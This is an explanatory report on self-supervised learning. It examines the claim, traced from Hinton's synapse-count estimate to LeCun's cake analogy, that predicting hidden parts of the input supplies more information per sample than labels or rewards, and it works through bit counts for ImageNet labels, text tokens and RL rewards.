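# Self-supervised learning and the claim that it supplies more information per sample than labels or rewards

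## Labels, rewards and hidden parts of the input as sources of learning

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network to predict one part of its input, such as the next word of a text or the missing frames of a video, from the rest. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and other computer scientists have argued that machines must get most of their general knowledge this way, because an image, a video or a page of text holds far more information than the label or reward that usually goes with it.

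A neural network is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In nearly all of the field, training runs an example through the formula, scores the output and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that improves the score. The argument over self-supervised learning is about where the score comes from and how much a network can learn from it. In Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), LeCun and Ishan Misra held that predicting hidden parts of the input gives a network far more feedback than labels or rewards do.

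### A falling cup

Researchers have collected many short videos of events like a cup falling off a table. *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense* (Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues, 2017) describes how 1,133 crowd workers filmed themselves acting out simple captions with everyday objects. They produced 108,499 clips, about four seconds long on average, in 174 classes, including one for things that fall "like a rock".

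In supervised learning, someone supplies the right answer with each example. The network takes in the whole clip and gives a score to each of the 174 classes, and training raises the score of the correct one. If a downward blur is enough to identify the class, training doesn't push the network to register whether the cup was glass or whether it broke. Goyal and colleagues made a similar complaint about earlier video datasets, where a network could often guess the label from a single frame.

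Reinforcement learning (RL) needs a learner that acts, so suppose the clip shows a robot arm moving the cup along the table and knocking it off. A program gives a reward of 1 if the cup ends upright on the table and 0 otherwise, so the arm gets 0 for the whole attempt, or episode. This reward doesn't show whether the grip, the speed or the direction was at fault.

In self-supervised learning, we hide the second half of the clip. The network sees the cup slide over the edge and has to predict where the cup is in each later frame, how it turns and whether it bounces. Nobody has to annotate the clip, because the video already contains what the network must predict. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a video model in roughly this way, though it predicts learned features of the missing patches instead of their pixels. They trained it partly on 168,000 clips from the Something-Something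 collection and later tested it using that collection's class labels, so the same footage can serve two kinds of learning.

### What makes a representation broad

When a network learns to complete videos, its representation is more useful to most people than the completed videos. The representation is the set of internal features (long lists of numbers) that the trained network computes from an input and that other tasks can reuse. To find out what a representation contains, researchers usually freeze the network, so that its weights no longer change, and train a very small classifier on its features. If the classifier only computes a weighted sum of the features for each class, it is called a linear probe. A linear probe can do little by itself, so if it does well, the features must already have contained the information in a form that is easy to use.

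A representation is broad if one frozen network serves many different tasks and each new task needs few labels. *IRIS* (2026), a study of image networks, compares models on nine tasks, including classification, depth estimation and object detection, because a good result on one task may only mean that the features happen to suit it. It keeps the networks frozen because fine-tuning would let each task change the features that the comparison is meant to measure. Assran and colleagues used six classification tasks and a slightly larger probe. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) aimed for a single frozen network for vision in general.

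*Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization* (2026) gives a small, clear example of learning from few labels. It uses CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and a frozen network that had learned its features without labels. A linear probe reached 90.1% accuracy, the network's reported maximum, with about 2,000 of the 50,000 available labels. This is good evidence that the features reduce the number of labels needed for this task, but it doesn't show whether they are useful for other tasks, since only one was tested.

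The definition allows other kinds of training to produce broad representations too. According to Siméoni and colleagues, researchers found early on that features learned from ImageNet, a large collection of hand-labelled photographs, also worked well for a wide range of other vision tasks. The breadth of a representation has to be measured, whichever kind of training produced it.

### Measuring information

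The claim that inputs hold "more information" needs a unit. A bit is the information gained from learning which of two equally likely outcomes occurred. Learning which of eight equally likely outcomes occurred gives three bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

Surprisal extends the idea to outcomes that are not equally likely, which is the usual case. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the outcome that occurred. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines an untrained language model that is given "The sky is" and assigns the next word, "blue", a probability of 0.001%. The surprisal is −log₂(0.00001), or about 16.6 bits. Once training has raised the probability of "blue" to one half, the surprisal of the same word is 1 bit. The number of bits in a word or a video frame therefore depends partly on the model's predictions.

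Entropy is the average surprisal of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the robot arm succeeds nine times in ten, the entropy of its reward is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. With two possible outcomes, such as pass and fail, entropy peaks at 1 bit, when the pass rate (the probability of success) is one half.

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose half of all falling cups are glass and half are plastic, and that nine in ten glass cups break but only one in ten plastic cups do. Someone who doesn't know a cup's material has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it will break, because the odds are even. Someone who knows the material has 0.47 bits. The mutual information between material and breakage is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Mutual information matters here because a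 hidden frame may contain millions of bits that are almost irrelevant to a later task.

These bits also differ from the bits that measure storage on a hard disk. Four seconds of uncompressed black video take up as much space as four seconds of a falling cup at the same resolution, but a network that already predicts black learns almost nothing from the black video.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and policy gradients

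Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and it is usually self-supervised. For language models the task is next-token prediction, a token being a word or a piece of a word. In an example from Sebastian Raschka, a chunk of five tokens provides four exercises: predict the second token from the first, the third from the first two, and so on. A mask prevents the model from using later tokens when it makes each prediction. At every position the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the surprisal of the token that came next, averaged over all positions. (Programs usually compute it with natural logarithms, so a probability of one half gives 0.693, equivalent to 1 bit.) The training program adjusts the weights to lower the loss and moves on to more text. The leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*,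 a report by the AI company Thinking Machines.

Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights on a smaller, more specific dataset. An image network might train on a few thousand labelled medical scans, while a language model often trains on instructions paired with good answers. For the language model, the loss stays the same as in pretraining, as Raschka points out, except that the training program may count only the tokens of the answer.

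In RL the model produces its own training material. The common method for language models is the policy gradient, which works as follows. The model writes, say, four solutions to a mathematics problem, and a checker finds one of them correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. Subtracting the average leaves +0.75 for the correct solution and −0.25 for each of the others; RL researchers call this difference the advantage. For every token in every solution, the training program then works out which change in the weights would make that token more likely, and multiplies the change by the advantage of the solution it belongs to. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the update in a form equivalent to this:

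change in weights ∝ advantage × ∇ log p(token | text before it)

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which the weights must move to increase the quantity after it. A positive advantage makes the tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. In the simpler versions, all tokens of a solution share one advantage, so a mistake that the model later corrected gets the same advantage as the step that solved the problem. Some methods train another network to estimate a separate value for each token. If all four solutions fail, every advantage is zero and, in the simpler versions, the model learns nothing from the attempt.

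The two procedures are similar. In *Lecture 4* of a course based on the book, Lambert computes the token probabilities for RL with the same one-position shift that pretraining uses. If text from a corpus replaces the model's own solutions and every advantage is set to 1, the formula above becomes the pretraining update. The procedures differ in who wrote the tokens and in whether a single number is used to score thousands of them.

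### Hard cases for the definition

Next-token prediction works like supervised learning. The model receives an input and scores a list of candidates against a correct answer, as with the 174 video classes. In TechTalks' *Self-supervised learning* (2020), LeCun calls the algorithms "really akin to supervised learning". Goyal and colleagues similarly describe video prediction as supervised training in which future frames are "free" labels. The difference is that the answers come from the data rather than from an annotator, which makes next-token prediction self-supervised. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) counts large language models among the method's successes. Self-supervised learning was previously called unsupervised learning. LeCun dropped that name in February 2019, when he changed the wording of his comparison of intelligence to a cake (Synced, 2019). He and Misra later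 called the old name misleading because it suggests learning with no supervision at all.

A language model learns without human labels, even though people wrote nearly everything it is trained on. A film review that ends in "four stars out of five" contains, in effect, a class label, and a model that predicts the last line is classifying the review. This is still self-supervised learning, because the rating is part of the input and the reviewer did not write it to train a network. But human authorship does limit what the success of language models can prove. They learned from text in which people had already picked out what was worth saying, and camera footage has not been sorted in this way.

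*A Survey on Self-supervised Learning* (2023) notes that some authors call any learning without human annotation self-supervised. That definition is too broad for an argument about prediction, because it would include methods that sort data into groups without predicting any hidden part of it.

Pairs of images and captions are harder to classify. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match images with their captions from the web. Siméoni and colleagues call this weakly supervised because the signal comes from metadata attached to the image. LeCun and Misra count learning from signals that occur together, such as video and sound, as self-supervised, and that description also fits images and their captions. Both classifications are defensible. But a caption is somebody's description of the image, which makes it more like a label than a soundtrack recorded from the same event as the video. "Weakly supervised"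 is the safer term for CLIP and similar models, especially when comparing them with models trained on images alone.

In fine-tuning on demonstrations, people or a stronger model write ideal answers for the model to imitate. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but this is supervised learning because someone supplied the answers as targets, and Thinking Machines use the term that way. They also point out that the information in a demonstration grows with its number of tokens, whereas a policy-gradient episode supplies a roughly constant amount regardless of its length. So a class label carries little information because it is short, not because it is a form of supervision, and a demonstration of a thousand tokens may hold as much information as a thousand tokens of ordinary text.

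### A warning about the word "supervised"

Writers who compare pretraining with RL often call pretraining "supervised learning". Dwarkesh Patel, for example, writes "supervised learning (aka pretraining)". The term makes sense because the model receives the right answer after each token during pretraining, whereas an RL learner that guesses "halcyon" for the color of the sky receives only a signal that it was wrong. Patel and LeCun are both making a case for the information in next-token prediction, but a reader who comes to Patel's essay after reading LeCun could easily mistake it for a defense of labels.

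From here on, self-supervised learning means training a model to predict hidden parts of its input, including all pretraining on plain text. Supervised learning means training on targets that someone supplied, whether class labels or written demonstrations. Where an author uses these terms differently, this report restates the argument using these definitions.

Claims about bits per sample also depend on what counts as a sample. In vision, a sample is usually an image or a video clip. In Patel's comparison, it is one token for pretraining but a whole episode for RL, and an episode can run to tens of thousands of tokens before the reward arrives.

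## The argument from Hinton's synapse count to LeCun's cake

The best-known argument for learning from the input began as an estimate about the human brain. Hinton divided the brain's number of connections by the number of seconds in a lifetime and concluded that no teacher could supply enough information to set every connection.

### One hundred thousand bits a second

Synapses are the connections between nerve cells. Learning changes their strength, much as training changes the weights of an artificial network. Hinton put their number at about 10^14, or a hundred trillion, and a lifetime at about 10^9 seconds, which is nearly 32 years. (Eighty years is 2.5 billion seconds, so the rounding hardly matters.) The division is short:

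10^14 synapses ÷ 10^9 seconds = 10^5 synapses per second

If each synapse needs about one bit to set it, the brain has to take in 100,000 bits of useful information every second for life.

Hinton's example of teaching is a mother who now and then says "that's a dog". Suppose she picks from 1,000 equally likely nouns, so that each remark carries about 10 bits. She would have to name 10,000 objects a second, day and night, to supply 100,000 bits a second. If she supplied only one bit a second, 100,000 synapses would have to share each bit. Hinton concluded that so much information can only come "from the input itself".

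People usually date this wording to 1996. Murphy (2011) gives that date in the draft textbook *Machine Learning*, but takes the quotation from Gorder's *Neural Networks Show New Promise for Machine Vision* (2006). Murphy applies the point to machines, arguing that labelled data is expensive and contains too little information to estimate a complex model's parameters reliably.

Hinton repeated the argument in a question-and-answer session on Reddit in November 2014, which KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014) covered a month later. LeCun quotes the answer in his lecture slides *Deep Learning* and adds that Hinton had been making the point since the late 1970s. Hinton now assigned the 10^14 connections to the whole brain, rather than to the visual system alone, and included proprioception, the sense of where one's own limbs are, in the input. He also wrote of "dimensions of constraint" instead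 of bits. That phrase comes from algebra, where an equation such as x + y = 10 leaves two unknowns with one dimension of freedom, and a second equation is needed to fix both. His conclusion was a little softer, since he now said the numbers "motivated" the idea that people must do a lot of unsupervised learning.

The argument holds even if the synapse count is badly wrong. *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*, the summary of an undated talk by Hinton, puts the human object recognition system at about a trillion synapses, a hundredth of the older figure for vision. The required rate then falls to 1,000 bits a second, which is still a hundred ten-bit labels every second.

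The assumption that each synapse needs its own bit matters much more. *Towards Machine Intelligence* (2016) uses the same two numbers to describe storage capacity: a brain with 10^14 synapses has room to record 10^5 bits a second for a lifetime. On that interpretation, the figure is an upper limit, and the brain may work well with far fewer bits.

Hinton also made a version of the argument without neuroscience. In *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images* (Hinton, 2006), he pointed out that the label on an image provides at most the logarithm of the number of classes in information, so a large network needs a great many labels to do well on new images. His remedy was to train each layer without labels to model the patterns in the layer below it, then use labels to adjust the network gently. He tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits. The network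 had layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units, which makes about 1.66 million weights. Its 50,000 labels, at 3.3 bits each for ten classes, supplied at most 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per weight.

The error rate on new digits was about 1.12%, against 1.6% for the best published result from a similar network that learned from labels alone. The pretraining used no extra images. It only made the network learn from the pixels as well as the labels, so the result is good evidence that pixels hold information a classifier can use. But the label-only network was already right 98.4% of the time, so the labels were useful too. Hinton's first stage was also a forerunner of self-supervised learning rather than an example of it, because the network reconstructed whole images instead of predicting hidden parts.

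### LeCun's cake

For a few years after Hinton's experiment, deep learning researchers were mainly interested in learning without labels. That interest fell around 2012, when purely supervised networks achieved excellent results in vision and speech, according to NYU's lecture slides *Unsupervised Learning*. LeCun made his cake comparison while supervised learning was still dominant.

He presented it at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2016. The bulk of the cake stands for unsupervised learning, the icing for supervised learning and the cherry for reinforcement learning. His slide gave each part a figure:

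| Part of the cake | What the machine predicts | Information, by LeCun's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry: "pure" reinforcement learning | A single reward, given once in a while | A few bits for some samples |
| Icing: supervised learning | A category or a few numbers for each input | 10 to 10,000 bits per sample |
| Cake: unsupervised or predictive learning | Any part of the input from any other part, such as future video frames | Millions of bits per sample |

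The proportions of the cake reflect the number of bits, not how hard each kind of learning is or how much a finished system depends on it. The low figure is for "pure" reinforcement learning, in which the learner gets nothing from an episode except its reward. Reinforcement learning researchers, including Pieter Abbeel, responded with a picture of a cake covered in cherries.

LeCun explicitly drew on Hinton's Reddit answer, which he placed just before the cake, but he reversed the argument. Hinton worked out from the size of the brain how much information it must need, whereas LeCun argued from the amount of information to the size of the machine: "The more you ask of the machine, the larger it can be." He also counted information per sample, where Hinton had counted it per second. Because a sample may be a photograph in one row of the table and a video clip in another, the three figures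 are rough orders of magnitude.

LeCun illustrated the two larger figures in a later interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so a label carries slightly less than 10 bits. His example of prediction was a task like the one with the falling cup, in which the whole second half of the clip serves as feedback, but he added that nobody yet knew how to do this properly. The largest figure therefore described a kind of training that didn't work at the time. The method he said had worked "unbelievably" well was filling in missing words, and a missing word carries far less than a million bits.

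Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) reported that LeCun revised the cake in February 2019, making self-supervised learning its bulk. The new name suits a learner that, in his view, gets the most feedback, and it excludes clustering (sorting data into groups). At a computer chip conference in San Francisco, LeCun said that the method still worked poorly on video, but that the next revolution in AI would come from self-supervised learning with huge amounts of data and very large networks.

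### The argument in numbered premises

Neither Hinton nor LeCun set the argument out formally. Put together, their versions come to this:

1. A large network has so many weights that it needs a great many constraints to determine them.
2. Labels and rewards supply few constraints.
3. The input supplies many.
4. A network that learns to predict its input acquires features that serve other tasks.

Therefore, most of what a large network learns must come from self-supervised learning.

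The first three premises establish only that the input has to be the main source of information, so they support clustering or data compression just as well as prediction. Only premise 4 favors prediction, and Hinton gave a reason for it in 2006. In a set of dog photographs, the pixels vary together in complicated ways because the dogs differ in position, size, shape and color. A network that models the pixels well has to represent those few causes, and some of them are much better clues to the word "dog" than any single pixel is. LeCun and Misra used the example of a sentence about one animal chasing another in the savanna, with both animals' names missing. To fill the gaps sensibly, a model must have learned that lions and cheetahs hunt antelope there, whereas cats chase mice in kitchens.

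LeCun believes that people learn quickly because they have knowledge of this kind. A learner driver beside a cliff already knows what will happen if the car turns toward the edge. He told Fridman that a simple reinforcement learner without a model of the world would have to go over the cliff thousands of times to find out.

These examples show what an ideal predictor would need to know. Experiments are needed to test whether real networks acquire such knowledge, chiefly ones that freeze a pretrained network and test its features on other tasks in language, speech and vision. Assessing premises 2 and 3 requires counting bits, but the count alone isn't enough. Language models have improved a great deal through reinforcement learning with about one bit of reward per episode, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model can learn only a little from such a small signal. And many of the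 bits in a video clip may be irrelevant to any later task.

The word "most" in the conclusion also refers only to the quantity of information. A robot could get nearly all its information from watching video and still depend on a few rewards to do anything its owners want. LeCun's analogy includes reinforcement learning as the cherry on the cake.

### Networks with more weights than constraints

A very small example shows that training a network works differently from school algebra, in which a hundred unknowns require a hundred equations. Premise 1 sounds like the algebra rule.

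Suppose a network has two weights, v and w, and predicts v × a + w × b from two inputs, a and b. Its training data is a single case, in which a and b are both 1 and the right answer is 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 will fit, including 2 and 0, or −5 and 7. If both weights start at zero, every training step changes them by the same amount, because the two inputs are equal, and training stops when each weight is 1. The data determined only the sum of the weights, while the starting point and the training rule determined how that sum was split between them.

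Given a new case with a = 1 and b = 0, the network predicts 1. If the two inputs matter equally, that is correct, and the network has generalized from less data than it has weights. If only a matters, the right answer is 2 and the network is wrong. So data doesn't have to fix every weight, as long as something else sets the rest in a way that suits the task.

AlexNet, the network that set off the supervised boom of 2012, shows the same thing on a large scale. It had 60 million weights. The original paper, a page of which appears in the NYU slides, notes that each label imposed 10 bits of constraint, which was too little to learn so many weights without considerable overfitting, that is, learning accidents of the training examples that don't hold for new ones. The training set had about 1.2 million photographs, so the labels supplied around 12 million bits, or one bit for every five weights.

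The designers' main remedy was to cut many smaller pictures out of each photograph. They used 32 positions across, 32 down, and a mirror image of each, which makes 2,048 versions. This added the designers' knowledge that a dog is still a dog when it moves slightly to the left or faces the other way, but no new photographs or labels. They reported that they would have had to use a much smaller network without these extra versions.

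AlexNet is evidence for both sides. Its overfitting is what premise 1 predicts, and the 2012 paper, which Hinton co-wrote, describes the problem in his terms, as bits of constraint set against a number of parameters. Yet the overfitting was reduced without learning to predict images. Labels and a few sensible assumptions were enough to train a network with five times as many weights as bits of constraint, and it beat its rivals on photographs it had never seen. That rules out premise 1 as a strict rule of one constraint per weight.

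The count of connections is also misleading because the number of independent facts needed to set them may be much smaller. AlexNet's second layer has 186,624 units, each with 1,200 inputs from the layer before. If every connection had its own weight, the layer would have about 224 million weights. It has 307,200, because the designers reused each small pattern detector at 729 positions across the image. A synapse count is like the 224 million, since it counts connections rather than the independent facts needed to set them.

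In VentureBeat's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses how AI might inform our understanding of the brain*, Hinton said that gradient descent (the usual step-by-step adjustment of weights) on billions of parameters "works much better than you'd expect" and improves with size. He took this as a sign that the brain may learn in a similar way, and still expected future systems to learn mostly without labels.

He can hold both views, because a weaker version of premise 1 survives. More information still helps a network that could manage with less, as his MNIST experiment showed when the same images produced about 30% fewer errors. But showing that more information helps doesn't show that the network needs it, so the conclusion has to be weaker too. Self-supervised learning may be the best source of broad knowledge without being the only possible one.

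### What the genome could supply

If something other than data can determine many of the weights, the obvious candidate in animals is evolution. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behavior is encoded in the genome rather than produced by a clever learning algorithm, supervised or unsupervised. According to Zador, a neuroscientist, animals start life with highly structured brains that let them learn the rest very quickly. He was responding to people who had inferred that animals must learn mostly without supervision, because young animals don't need the enormous numbers of labels that artificial networks do.

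*Complex computation from developmental priors* lists newly hatched turtles that head for the sea and mice that react to a looming shape, and it cites evidence that humans recognize face-like patterns in the womb. A turtle that had to learn the direction of the sea by trial and error would die after only a few attempts.

The natural reply is that the genome is far too small. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four possibilities, so it holds at most 6 billion bits. At one bit per synapse, that would set 0.006% of Hinton's 10^14 synapses. Spread over his 10^9 seconds, it comes to six bits per second, hardly more than the mother supplies by naming dogs.

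Zador accepts that the wiring diagram is much too complex for the genome to list. He concludes that the genome must hold it in compressed form, and he calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck". AlexNet's repeated detectors show how such compression can work, since one short rule sets hundreds of connections at once. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* develops the idea in a computer model with two loops. Learning adjusts a network within one lifetime, while evolution adjusts the small genome from which each new network grows. In the model, the small genome pushed networks toward simple circuits that they could reuse and adapt. This makes Zador's proposal more plausible, though such a model can't show how much of what a person knows is innate.

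A rule can produce wiring that is regular or that the species has needed for many thousands of generations, but it can't encode facts that differ from one life to the next, such as the vocabulary of English or the face of one's grandmother. The brain has to learn these from experience, and they make up much of the broad knowledge that Hinton and LeCun had in mind.

Evidence also suggests that experience shapes quite basic parts of the brain. In his 2006 chapter, Hinton noted that the cortex looks much the same throughout and that functions can move to a different area after early damage, which suggests one general learning procedure. He called the view that the cortex's feature detectors are innate "increasingly untenable". His position can be combined with the one in Zador's paper, published thirteen years later. The genome could specify the overall layout, the learning procedure and some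 urgent behaviors, while the cortex learns its features from the input.

Zador's argument is a stronger objection to the cake as a picture of where intelligence comes from. Innate structure came from natural selection, which gives very little feedback, only whether an animal leaves descendants. In LeCun's terms, that feedback is a cherry. The equivalent method for artificial networks is to change weights at random and keep the changes that help. Hinton dismissed it as "hopelessly inefficient" when there are many weights, because each small change has to be tested on many images. A compact genome makes the search easier, since there is much less to vary, but evolution still needed hundreds of millions of years and an immense number of animals.

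No laboratory can repeat that at full scale. Engineers can build in some structure by hand, as AlexNet's designers did, or copy what they understand of the brain. Each useful assumption reduces how much a network has to learn from data. The rest has to come from a plentiful source of information, and the input is by far the largest available. How much more information it supplies than a label or a reward depends on how one measures the information.

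## How many bits a label, a reward and a hidden part of the input carry

"Bits per sample" can mean four different quantities, and switching between them in an argument can produce an error of a factor of thousands. One example of a sample is a photograph of a dog with the label "golden retriever".

The raw size of the label "golden retriever" is 128 bits, the space its sixteen characters take up on a disk at 8 bits each. Its entropy is about 10 bits if there are 1,000 equally common classes. Its surprisal is 0.15 bits for a network that gives it a probability of 0.9, and 20 bits for one that gives nearly all the probability to "cat" and one in a million to "golden retriever". The fourth quantity is the information about its training data that the network retains in its weights when training ends, and a single label may add almost nothing to it.

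Retention is the hardest of the four to measure, but it is the quantity that a claim about learning is really about.

### The labels and pixels of ImageNet

Graves and Ranzato (2018), in *Unsupervised Deep Learning*, a tutorial at the NeurIPS conference, did the count for ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, starting with their labels:

1.28 million × log₂(1,000) ≈ 12.8 million bits (12.8 megabits)

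At 128 × 128 pixels, with three colors per pixel and 8 bits per color, a photograph takes up 393,216 bits:

1.28 million × 393,216 ≈ 500 billion bits (500 gigabits)

The labels take up 1.6 megabytes and the photographs 63 gigabytes, about 39,000 times as much.

This count overstates how much information the images carry, because it compares the entropy of the labels with the raw size of the images. Neighboring pixels tend to be similar, so a good model can predict much of a photograph from the rest of it, and the entropy of the images is well below 500 gigabits. Raw size also depends on arbitrary choices. Doubling the height and width of every photograph would quadruple the ratio, even though the photographs would show the same things. But the conclusion survives a large correction, because photographs compressed to a tenth of their size would still hold 3,900 times as many bits as the labels.

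Graves and Ranzato added that a large image network, with about 30 million weights, can memorize ImageNet's labels even when they are randomly shuffled. It could not memorize random pixels, because 30 million weights stored at 32 bits each hold less than one gigabit. Such a network therefore has to discard nearly all of the pixel data it learns from.

### A token of text, from 16 bits to 3

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made a similar count for language models in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000. An untrained model treats every token as equally likely, so the next token carries about 16 bits. Once the model has learned only how common each token is, the next token carries about 11 bits on average. When the model can also use the preceding text, the figure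 falls to about 3 bits, and Ord thinks it stays near there for most of training.

Three bits per token is less than the entropy of one ImageNet label. If a sample is a token, self-supervised learning doesn't supply more information per sample than a class label does, at least by this measure. The surprisal of a label also falls as a classifier improves, so the two may be closer than they look. Text's advantage is its quantity. A page of a thousand tokens supplies about 3,000 bits, and 15 trillion tokens, the training set of one recent model, supply about 45 trillion bits. All the labels in ImageNet supply 12.8 million bits.

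Ord checked the figure of 3 bits against the size of GPT-4. He estimated that the model has about 10¹² weights, which take up roughly 3 × 10¹³ bits, and that it was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. That is about 3 bits of storage per token, the same as his estimate of the surprisal. The match surprised him, and he guessed that the inefficiencies in learning the bits and in storing them roughly cancel out.

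It was probably a coincidence. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion weights, about 32 gigabytes on disk, that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The same division gives 0.017 bits of storage per token. A token of text doesn't become 180 times less surprising because the model is smaller, so a model's storage doesn't measure how much information each token supplied.

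### What stays in the weights

The number of bits used to store a model's weights also overstates how much the model can memorize. Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model can get better at predicting them only by memorizing them. They enlarged the dataset until the memorized total stopped rising, and found a limit of about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

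The limit depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per weight when small models memorized random labels, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model with 8 billion weights could hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits for each token it trained on. If each token had a surprisal of about 3 bits, the weights could store less than 0.1% of that information.

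These limits are upper bounds on how much a model could retain. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the loss curve, which records the model's surprisal throughout training, to estimate how much it does retain. Suppose that a model's surprisal averages 4 bits per token while it trains on a billion tokens, and that the finished model would average 3 bits per token on the same text. The total surprisal during training is 4 billion bits. Three billion of those bits would remain even for the finished model, because they come from details it can't predict, such as the name a stranger chose for a dog. The other billion bits are the estimate of what the model learned.

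This subtraction was only a plausible rule of thumb until *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proved that its result is an upper bound on the length of a description of the trained weights, given the training procedure.

The estimate grows more slowly than the data. With the scaling figures Finzi and colleagues use, a model trained on ten times as much text retains only about five times as many bits from it. Common patterns appear early in training, and later text mostly repeats them.

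*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tighter method. A student model generates many candidate texts, and a better-trained teacher model chooses which ones the student trains on. Anyone with the student's starting weights and the same random numbers can regenerate the candidates, so a description of the trained student only has to record the teacher's choices. When the two models' predictions already match, recording a choice takes almost no bits. By this method, describing a language model with a well-balanced ratio of weights to data takes about 1 bit per weight. If that held for GPT-4, with the proportions Ord assumed, GPT-4 would have kept about 0.1 bits per token.

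### Being told the answer, and being told "right" or "wrong"

Patel compares pretraining with RL in terms of surprisal. Suppose a model must answer a question with one token, and let p be its pass rate. Next-token prediction trains the model on the correct token, whose surprisal is −log₂ p.

In RL the model finds out only whether its own guess was right. The average information in that news is the entropy of the reward, which weights the surprisal of "right" and of "wrong" by their probabilities:

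H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Pass rate p | Told the answer, −log₂ p | Told only right or wrong, H(p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 16.6 bits | 0.00018 bits |
| 1/100 | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.9 | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |

The first row describes an untrained model that guesses among 100,000 tokens. Almost every guess fails, and a failure rules out just one token. A correct guess would provide the full 16.6 bits, as much as being told the answer, but the model would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of getting even one right. The limit of one bit per pass-or-fail episode therefore applies to the average, and a rare success can carry far more.

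The two curves cross at a pass rate p of one half, with pretraining ahead below it and RL ahead above it. Patel argues that plotting p on an ordinary scale from 0 to 1 is misleading because it makes the two look evenly matched. On his reading of the scaling laws (the regular relations between computing power and performance), raising p from 1/100,000 to 1/10,000 takes about as much computation as raising it from 1/10,000 to 1/1,000. He therefore uses a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold step has the same width. The range from 1/100,000 to 1 covers five such steps, and the part above one half, where RL is ahead, takes up only the last 6% of the axis.

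The choice of scale is debatable. Scaling laws usually describe the loss and don't directly predict the pass rate. Cutting errors from 10% to 1% may take as much computation as reaching a 90% pass rate did, and a scale that reflected this would stretch the region where RL appears to do well. Patel's point about the start of training doesn't depend on the scale, since a model with a tiny pass rate on a hard task gets almost no information from a pass-or-fail reward.

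### A test with two possible answers

The last row of the table looks wrong because it implies that a model with a pass rate of 0.9 learns three times as much from a "right" or "wrong" label as from the answer itself.

When a question has only two possible answers, a reward reveals the answer just as a label does. Suppose a model predicts whether a falling cup will break and gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. If it guesses "yes" and the reward marks that guess wrong, the answer must be "no". The two signals therefore carry the same information, but the formulas give 0.15 bits for one and 0.47 for the other.

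They differ because they measure different things. The 0.15 bits are the surprisal in the case where the answer turns out to be "yes". If it turns out to be "no", the surprisal is 3.32 bits. The 0.47 bits are an average over both outcomes. Averaging the first signal in the same way gives

0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits

and the difference disappears.

Once there are three possible answers, a label carries more information than a reward. If the model gives the answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, learning the right one gives it 1.49 bits on average. If it guesses with the same probabilities, hearing "right" or "wrong" gives it 0.91 bits on average. The reward can never carry more information on average than the label, because anyone who knows the answer can work out whether the guess was right. RL seems to provide more in half of Patel's graph only because the graph compares one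 outcome with an average.

The correction does not change the first row of the table. When 100,000 tokens are equally likely, each has a surprisal of 16.6 bits, so the average is also 16.6 bits. The error made RL look better than it is for a model that usually succeeds, but Patel's main claim is about models that usually fail.

### The price of guessing

The size of the gap thus depends on the number of possible answers. Learning theorists reached the same conclusion by counting mistakes instead of bits. *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (Daniely and Halbertal, 2013) compares a learner that is given the correct label after each guess with one that is told only whether its guess was right. The paper assumes that an opponent picks the hardest possible questions, and k is the number of labels.

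If some rule available to the learner fits all the data, the second learner makes at most 8k log k times as many mistakes as the first. On problems where the answer to one question gives no clue to any other, it makes at least (k − 1)/2 times as many. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) later removed the logarithm from the upper limit, so the worst-case ratio is proportional to k. Daniely and Halbertal found that when no rule fits perfectly, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule grows only by a factor of about the square root of k. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the factor is in the tens of thousands when a rule fits all the data and a few hundred when none does.

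*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, an undated blog post, describes a small experiment in which a network had to memorize one number between 1 and N. When training supplied the number, the network needed two episodes whatever N was. With a right-or-wrong reward, it needed 19 episodes for N = 10, 129 for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500.

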